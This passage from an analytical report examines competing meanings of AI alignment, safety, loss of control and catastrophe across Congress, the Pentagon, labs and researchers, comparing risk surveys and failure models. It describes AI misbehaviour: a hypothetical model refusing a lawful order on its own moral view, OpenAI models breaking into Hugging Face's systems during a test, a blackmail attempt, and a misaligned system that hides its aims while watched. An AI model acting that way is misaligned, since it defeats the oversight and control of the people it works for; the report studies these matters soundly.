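Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, raised a case where these senses differ. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, he worried that an AI system could prevent US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Ten months earlier, Krishnamoorthi had praised Claude for refusing to write a blog post promoting anorexia, saying, "That is how AI should work". Both members were talking about a model that declines a request because it would be wrong to help, but they reacted differently because of what was being requested and who was asking.

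Suppose an officer lawfully orders an airstrike and asks a model to plan it. The model declines, explaining that it considers the strike immoral.

| Sense of alignment | Who uses it | Is the model aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | Safety researchers and technical lab staff | Not with the officer; with the developer only if the developer wanted such refusals |
| Follows the developer's written rules | Lab staff | Possibly under a document that relies on judgement; probably not under Microsoft's draft, unless a rule forbids the task |
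| Obeys the law | Krishnamoorthi, some legal researchers | No if compared with a soldier; generally yes if compared with a civilian contractor |
| Shares human values | Krishnamoorthi | No agreed answer |
| Has no political bias | The White House | Depends on whether the objection counts as ideological |

In the technical sense, whether the model is aligned depends on whose wishes it is judged by, because the developer and the officer want different things. A safety researcher would ask whether the developer had trained the model to refuse this kind of order or was surprised by the refusal. If the developer was surprised, the model is misaligned with both of them, even if the strike really was immoral.

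Under Microsoft's draft, a model that acted on its own moral view would be putting its autonomy above human control. It would have to refuse a task that Microsoft's rules prohibited, but it would still have to let the officer switch it off and use something else. Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, so the model could refuse without a specific rule requiring it and still be acting as the company intended.

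The legal answer depends on whether the model is more like a soldier or a civilian contractor. A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence under US military law, while a contractor who declines to help generally does not. Krishnamoorthi's two requirements could also conflict here, since someone could think the law requires obedience but human values require refusal. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and doesn't settle whether a moral objection to killing is another. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, so it might not apply to the officer's model.

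The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the same issues, although it began over contract terms rather than Claude refusing an order in the field. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon since 2024 on the condition that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon then sought to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic kept its limits, and in March the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The government can exclude a supplier with that status from defence contracts because of risks such as spying or sabotage.

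Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a claim about whether a model would do what its users intend. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. More reliable models could remove the first objection but not the second.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, objected to the values built into Claude. In an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*, he complained of a policy preference "baked into the model through its constitution". Semafor quotes him as saying that Boeing was welcome to build commercial jets with Claude, but that Lockheed Martin should not use it to design weapons for the Pentagon. Michael saw the constitution as a source of bias, whereas Anthropic's staff treat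 it as the standard for judging whether Claude behaves as it should.

Contract limits and trained values are separate. Deleting a contract clause would not change how Claude responds to an order, and a company could sell a completely obedient model under a contract that prohibits certain uses. The appeals court in Washington nevertheless connected them when it upheld the designation two to one in September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is close to McGuire's concern.

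A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

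Anthropic's supporters in court included former officials as well as lab staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of its competitors, filed a brief supporting the company, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. AFPI, a policy institute that backed the government in court, argued that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations".

### How well AI experts know the technical terms

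Many AI experts have had little contact with the research behind the technical sense of alignment. Field asked the 111 experts in the survey described earlier how well they knew four terms from safety research, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Ensuring that AI reliably pursues human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
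| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek certain things, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field misreports one of these results in the paper's abstract, writing that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence. Those 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of the term. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

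Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, and 43% had at most heard of the term even though the idea is basic to the field. The contrast is sharper among academics, where 26% were unfamiliar with that term and 70% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

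People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts. Familiarity with the term correlated only weakly (-0.23) with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. That corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers, so unfamiliar vocabulary by itself explains little of the disagreement.

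Even the 47% who knew the alignment problem well may have understood it differently from one another. Field's definition refers to human values and interests, which is closer to Krishnamoorthi's wording than to the narrower idea of an AI doing what its developer intends.

### Safety and security

Engineers in other fields usually distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intentional. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) recommends the same distinction for AI. It defines a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car might be safe in ordinary traffic but insecure because a hacker could take it over.

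Accidental errors and deliberate attacks require different tools. To detect accidental errors in a message, a sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message that the recipient calculates again. But an attacker can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so detecting tampering requires a secret key that the sender and recipient share and the attacker lacks. Similarly, a test showing that a model behaves well with ordinary users may reveal little about how it behaves when someone is trying to manipulate it.

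Other experts define safety more broadly. As Lin and colleagues note, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. A criminal tricking a model into writing malicious software is therefore a safety problem under that report's definition, but a security problem under Lin and colleagues' definition.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, an incident that fits neither definition well. It was a safety failure at OpenAI, where nobody had intended the break-in, and a security breach at Hugging Face. But Lin and colleagues describe attackers as people or organisations, such as hackers, criminal groups and hostile states, whereas this attacker was an AI system.

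For officials, "security" often means national security. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" without adding "security". A year later, the House science committee considered a bill to establish the centre in law. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* called it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", with "Security" in place of "Standards".

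It is unclear whether national security includes AI that acts against its developers' wishes. At the 2025 hearing, Clark asked the government to test models for national security risks and for "further afield ones", such as the blackmail attempt. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wanted a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of people turning it into a weapon. Beall's proposal would treat loss of control as a national security matter, whereas under Clark's wording an agency with a strict national security remit could leave it to somebody else.

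Academics also disagree about which of AI's harms count as safety issues. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat catastrophes from future systems as central and bias or privacy as marginal. Where the boundary is drawn influences whom governments invite to advise them. Their definition includes bias, which the UK institute dropped as a focus when it changed its name.

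In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue against equating AI safety with threats to humanity's survival. They reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Undesirable behaviour, the category that includes research on whether AI systems accept correction, was the least common of their eight types of risk. These results show that published safety work covers much more than extinction, but they are a poor guide to how much of that work addresses each risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for the word "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which favours papers on noisy data. They also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023.

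In practice, members of Congress count many kinds of harm as AI risk. At the April 2026 roundtable, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about pornographic images of real people. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. A member could support that funding with any of these harms in mind, and might then find that it paid for research on something else.

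### Three senses of loss of control

"Loss of control" can refer to a single system escaping its limits, a lasting takeover by AI, or a gradual transfer of decisions from people to machines. Recent bills in Congress deal mostly with escapes. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it if a model posed an unacceptable risk, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Another bill would give companies seven days to report incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight, PYMNTS reports. Both bills depend on people being able to end an incident once they know about it.

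A takeover would be different because people could not regain control afterwards. Representative Tokuda had this in mind when she asked about an independent "AGI or ASI actor". Representative Brad Sherman's bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, is also about this possibility. It distinguishes AI as a tool in human hands from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives, and addresses only the second.

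Politicians sometimes switch between senses of "loss of control" without saying so. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning AI that could surpass human cognition and performance, Sanders cited almost daily stories of companies losing control of their technology, Common Dreams reported. Those stories were about models escaping, while a ban on superhuman AI mainly protects against AI taking over. It would not by itself prevent a less capable model from escaping a test and damaging someone else's systems.

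In the gradual version, no AI system has to disobey anyone. A benefits agency might begin by letting AI draft its decisions, then stop reading most of them, and eventually have no staff who could do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call the society-wide version of this process "gradual disempowerment" in a 2025 paper. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this incentive would weaken as AI replaced both. A kill switch would still work, but using it could shut down services that people relied on. Incident reporting wouldn't help much either, because people might lose control without any distinct incident.

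Part of military officials' worry about control is that a model might stop working when they need it. If a model began acting outside its limits during an operation and was successfully shut down, a safety researcher would probably say control had been regained, but Katsas's opinion suggests that a commander who depended on the model might see the shutdown itself as the failure. The Kill Switch Act could create this conflict within the government, since Homeland Security might order a model suspended while the Pentagon was using it.

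## What counts as a catastrophe, and how likely each group thinks one is

Whether a loss of control counts as a catastrophe depends on how much harm it causes, and definitions set very different thresholds. California law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The survey of national security practitioners used more than 10 million deaths, and the poll at the Summit on Existential Security used human extinction or permanent disempowerment. People's probability estimates for these events range from less than 0.1% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions, so the raw numbers are a poor guide to how much the groups disagree.

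### Thresholds in law and company policy

State lawmakers have set some of the lowest thresholds. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.

The size of the harm isn't enough by itself. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

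- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes information a model provides if people could find it in much the same form elsewhere.

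New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The firm also asked how a company could test in an isolated environment for harms that appear only at scale in the real world. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original definition with California's, including its conditions and exclusions. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

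OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which the company rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also cover many smaller harms.

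In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the legal figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Employees who work on legal compliance could therefore mean very different events by "catastrophe" than those who work on the company's own risk thresholds, even though both groups follow company policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August, so its higher threshold may change.

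These thresholds serve different purposes. A law requiring companies to report incidents would be of little use if it applied only after millions of deaths. People who study threats to humanity's survival need a much higher threshold, or ordinary industrial disasters would far outnumber the events they care about. A probability estimated for one threshold is therefore misleading when applied to another.

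### One cyberattack under eight definitions

Suppose a frontier model plays a central part in a cyberattack on hospitals and power grids that kills 200 people and costs $120 billion. The table shows which definitions the attack would meet.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Does the attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Depends on who controlled the model |
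| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 | $1 billion in property | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | No |
| Saeri and colleagues (Delphi) | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | Yes, on cost alone |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | More than 10 million | None | No |
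| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive, within five years | None | No |
| Summit poll | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | No |

Under the state laws, whether the attack counts depends on how it happened. It would count if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight or had evaded its developer's control. It probably wouldn't count if a criminal had directed the model throughout, because human-directed conduct qualifies only when the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would then apparently have no duty to report the 200 deaths as a critical safety incident, unless the criminal had stolen the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader here, since its cyber category includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

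The Delphi panel's definition has a much higher threshold for deaths than the *Preparedness Framework*, but a lower one for money. On the Delphi scale, 200 deaths would count as "severe", one level below "catastrophic", so the attack is catastrophic only because of its cost. If it cost $60 billion instead, it would fall into a gap, because "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, after a pilot test showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

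Most of these results would reverse if AI systems permanently took over the world's governments without killing anyone or destroying any property. Many people at the summit would consider this among the worst possible outcomes, and it would meet their poll's definition. It could also meet the Delphi definition, which includes harms such as global democratic collapse. But it would not meet either state's definition of catastrophic risk, and it would not count in the IST survey or LEAP because nobody had died.

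### The estimates

Each estimate below applies only to its own event and period.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Medians: experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from each of 24 AI risks | Five years from late 2025 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 |
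| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI operating outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | Most chose 1% to under 5%; 26% of respondents chose 10% or more |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Human extinction caused by AI | Within 50 years | A majority chose less than 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Expert medians: 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
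| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, if AI progress is rapid | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Expert medians: 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Summit poll | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25% |

No survey provides a comparable estimate for lab staff. The nearest evidence is the p(doom) figures given by individual employees and executives, which are their estimates of the probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of extinction. A public argument about these figures began in September 2026.

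LEAP's experts gave a harm event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. They also thought that, if one happened at all, it had an even chance of happening by 2035, which suggests a probability of about 31% by that year. Members of the public gave the event about half the probability that experts and superforecasters did, so popular alarm about AI doesn't explain the high forecasts for disasters of this size.

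In the Delphi study, experts gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe to AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks (21%), assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections specific to AI. When the experts instead assumed cost-effective protections, both estimates fell to 12%. Only five of the 24 risks then stayed above 10%: these two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

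Answers to the summit poll varied widely around the median, even though organisers had gathered the group because of its concern about humanity's survival. The middle half of the 59 answers ranged from 14% to 50%, the lowest was 5% and the highest was 95%. Nine people put the chance at 70% or more.

### Why the estimates don't fit on one scale

The most obvious obstacle is that the events differ in size. More than 10% of humanity is over 800 million people, about 80 times the IST survey's threshold of 10 million. Any catastrophe that kills 800 million people also meets that threshold, so the larger event can't be more likely than the smaller one over the same period. A LEAP expert who gives the larger event a 5% chance by 2050 is therefore much more worried than a security practitioner who gives the smaller one the same chance.

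The threshold for a catastrophe may have a large effect on the estimates. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel, with a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, gave most risks at least 10% over almost the same period. But the forecasters also differed, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. In LEAP, however, superforecasters thought a harm event slightly more likely than experts did.

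The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the length of time considered. If a risk had a constant 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years would be 41%. But the chance in each period could rise as AI improves or fall as defences improve, so arithmetic alone cannot turn the Delphi results into forecasts for 2050.

The Delphi percentages also can't be combined with one another. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the headline result this way, because the panel never estimated the combined probability and the risks are probably linked. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

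California counts only harm from a single incident, whereas the Delphi panel estimated harm over five years, and some of its experts may have included accumulated losses. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses to Americans from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. Five years at that rate would come to more than $100 billion. Much of this crime may have nothing to do with AI, but losses that build up this way could pass the Delphi threshold without any event that people would recognise as a catastrophe.

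LEAP's forecasts for a global catastrophe depend on how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Combining these into a single forecast would require estimating how likely each scenario is, along with the possibilities between them. AI's mathematical proofs of late 2026 already go beyond an assistant's work, which makes the slow figures less relevant, but the rapid scenario also requires physical skills.

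The surveys also differ in how they attribute harm to AI. The summit's question didn't mention AI, and one respondent attributed most of their estimate to the effects of technology more broadly, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. LEAP asked about both AI-related catastrophes and catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for an AI-related one.

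The choice of average can also change a result. The median answer at the summit was 25%, but the mean was 34% because a minority of very high answers raised it. The Delphi percentages are means and LEAP's are medians, so the Delphi figures would probably be higher even if the two panels held similar views.

### How similar numbers hide different beliefs

The security practitioners' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put the chance at 10% or more. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Officials and safety researchers seem to share much the same fear, but they expect very different things to happen afterwards.

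Most practitioners put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people by 2050 below 5%. A respondent who gave 5% for such a catastrophe and 33% for loss of control would see AI outside human control as usually a serious problem that people survive. Even if every catastrophe began with a loss of control, this respondent would expect at most about one loss of control in seven to kill that many people. The share would be lower still because the catastrophe question covered a longer period.

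Shlegeris regards AI takeover as the main reason to expect massive loss of life in the next decade. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who estimates that if AI takes over, about half of the people now alive will die, with about a 25% chance of complete extinction. The estimate of half is an average over many possible outcomes, so everyone might die in some takeovers and almost nobody in others.

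Together, these views imply roughly a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that is followed by extinction, and at least a 15% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For takeovers to kill half of humanity on average, at least 44% of them must kill more than a tenth, and 44% of the 35% chance of takeover is about 15%. LEAP's median expert gave an event of that size only a 5% chance by 2050, even with rapid progress. The comparison is loose, because LEAP counts only deaths within a five-year period and Greenblatt's estimate of extinction allows up to 300 years after the takeover.

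Part of the difference probably comes from the phrase "outside human control". In their open answers, several practitioners described a gradual loss of control, in which oversight erodes as people hand work to AI. Someone picturing this could reasonably think loss of control likely and mass death unlikely. Shlegeris's "takeover" is a narrower and more extreme event. If the two sides met and compared only the 33% and the 35%, they would think they agreed when they don't, and they might discover the disagreement only when they had to decide how drastic a response to prepare.

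The summit's respondents also disagreed about what they were predicting. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. If these two people gave the same percentage for disempowerment, the first could be predicting a much less harmful outcome than the second.

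### How much risk people would accept

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to accept the risk. The preface to the IST survey describes how the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge the odds in 1942 that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues gave security practitioners a similar choice, asking what level of catastrophic risk would be worth tolerating for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI.

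The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. The remaining responses included 24% who were too uncertain to name a limit. The highest limits may depend on what people expect to happen otherwise. Someone who believes that China will build equally dangerous systems anyway might think American restraint would add little safety, and so accept a risk that they would reject if everybody could stop.

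Of the 56 respondents who gave both a concrete limit and a concrete estimate of the risk, 45% put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 in a higher range than their own limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it lower. The survey combines the first two groups and reports that 61% judged the risk to be at or above the most they would accept.

Some of the published descriptions overstate this important finding. The preface attributes the view to a majority of respondents, but only 34 of the 111 participants expressed it, or 61% of the 56 who answered both questions. Another description has most experts placing the risk above their own limit, but only 45% of the 56 did so. Those who chose the same range for both answers might be slightly above or below their limit. People who didn't answer both questions may also think differently from those who did.

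Still, the result shows that at least 25 people with relevant experience think the country is heading for more risk than it should accept, so the worry is harder to dismiss as peculiar to safety researchers. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue from the Delphi results that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management systems.

Neither the state laws nor OpenAI's policies set a comparable limit. California's definition covers "foreseeable and material" risks without stating how probable a material risk must be, and SB 53 leaves large developers to define the thresholds they use to assess their models. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a highly capable model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on capability tiers and an overall judgement of whether the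 remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator and a company that agreed on the odds of a model killing thousands of people could therefore still lack a common rule for deciding whether to release it.

One reason to avoid a numerical limit is that nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to enforce it. A company told to keep the risk below 1% could produce an estimate of 0.9%, and an official would struggle to prove it wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Their respondents were split over acceptable risk, but 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% said AI should not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states.

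## How each group expects AI to fail

People who agree on how likely a catastrophe is may still expect it to happen in different ways. A person's failure model is their account of how AI would cause serious harm, and it influences what they would do first. Six failure models cover most of what the three groups fear. Many people hold more than one, but they emphasize different ones. National security practitioners rank misuse highest and members of Congress talk mostly about China, while the classic worry among safety researchers is an AI system with aims of its own.

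### An adversary misuses AI

In the simplest kind of failure, the AI does what a malicious user wants. A group lacks the skill to carry out an attack, and a developer releases a model that can provide that skill. The attackers get around the model's safeguards, or they remove the safeguards from an open model, which anyone can download and modify. They can then attempt something that used to take a team of specialists. A cyberattack could cause damage within hours. A biological attack would still require laboratory work, but the harm could spread much further.

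When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked national security practitioners to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation, another kind of misuse, came second with 51%. On defence, they were more worried about institutions than technology, and 59% chose slow response as one of the most significant gaps.

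Malicious use was also the most common worry among the AI researchers in the UCL survey, although only 10.6% mentioned it. This figure isn't comparable with the practitioners' percentage, because the practitioners ranked three options from a list and the researchers described one worry in their own words. A separate category, "misuse", was meant for incorrect or inappropriate use and accounted for 9.9%. The two categories weren't clearly separated, since Karanam's example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious.

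The heads of AI companies seem to share this fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its journalists ask almost every AI leader in private which risk worries them most, and nearly all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. The article describes this as plausible rather than likely, and doesn't name the leaders or say how many were asked. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI raised a similar concern publicly in an open letter to Congress (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). They warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of dangerous hands.

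This failure model is persuasive because it doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own, and a single capable attacker could be enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which biological agents accounted for only 0.02% of past terrorist attacks. If such attacks are rare because they are difficult, AI could quickly make them more common by making them easier, but it will matter less if the reason is that few terrorists want to attempt them.

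Sceptics argue that written knowledge was never the main obstacle, because laboratory work depends on practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. They worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

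The result is less reassuring than it looks because only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. The benefit was much larger on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted.

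AI models have improved a great deal since Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

### A rival state gains the lead

AI could also work as intended for a hostile government. A rival, which in American debate nearly always means China, could build better systems or put them to use sooner. It could use that lead to improve its weapons, intelligence and cyber operations until the United States can no longer deter it. The rival could then win a war or get its way by threatening one. One national security practitioner suggested that the decisive contest might instead be over whose models other countries' governments, militaries and businesses come to rely on.

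Discussion of AI in Congress is mostly about the risk of losing the race to China. The January 2026 review of members' public statements found that most members who talked about AI were thinking about US-China relations, and that the most conservative were more likely to focus only on that. Of the 21 members it listed as taking AGI seriously, seven, including six Republicans, seemed to worry mainly or only about losing the race. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the country falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

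AI researchers hardly mention geopolitics. It came up in 0.2% of the UCL answers, and the example Karanam gives is a fear of a new cold war rather than of one side losing it. The respondents came from more than 90 countries, so many had no particular reason to want an American victory.

Those who argue for speed say that one country's restraint achieves little if its rival carries on. The American lead is also small. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a small lead could grow quickly, and a government that fell behind then might never catch up.

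Critics answer that the race itself is dangerous. A country that skips safety tests to stay ahead may end up with a powerful system it can't control, and a rival that expects to lose may decide to attack early. Among the practitioners, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk.

Supporters of racing reply that any agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce. The practitioners' answers reflect this difficulty. Although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, only 44% considered international coordination an effective safeguard against catastrophic risk, the lowest share for any measure they rated.

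### A misaligned system hides its aims

The AI itself may become the adversary. In this scenario, developers train a capable system to act on its own, but its goals turn out slightly different from the ones they intended. The system works out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed, so it behaves well whenever they might be watching. It also works out that more money, more computing power and less interference would help it achieve almost any goal. Once people can no longer stop it, it has no reason to keep hiding its goals.

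McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven people accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may have held either view, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. In the UCL survey, 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 3.4% concerned existential risk.

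A few members of Congress have similar fears. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, has said he became much more worried about AI because of an analogy with evolution, which has produced many living things that rely on deception.

Ordinary testing can't easily show whether an AI system shares its developers' aims or only acts as if it does, because both kinds of system would pass the same tests. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of what a system would do unobserved. This also makes the theory of deceptive AI hard to disprove, since its supporters can explain good behaviour as part of the deception. Better evidence would have to come from examining how a system works internally or from catching one behaving differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching.

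Alex Turner, one of the two interviewees who rejected the takeover story, argued that language models haven't turned out like genies that grant wishes in disastrously literal ways. People can describe what they want in a few words and usually get it. Turner thought an AI might take over, but only if a person asked it to.

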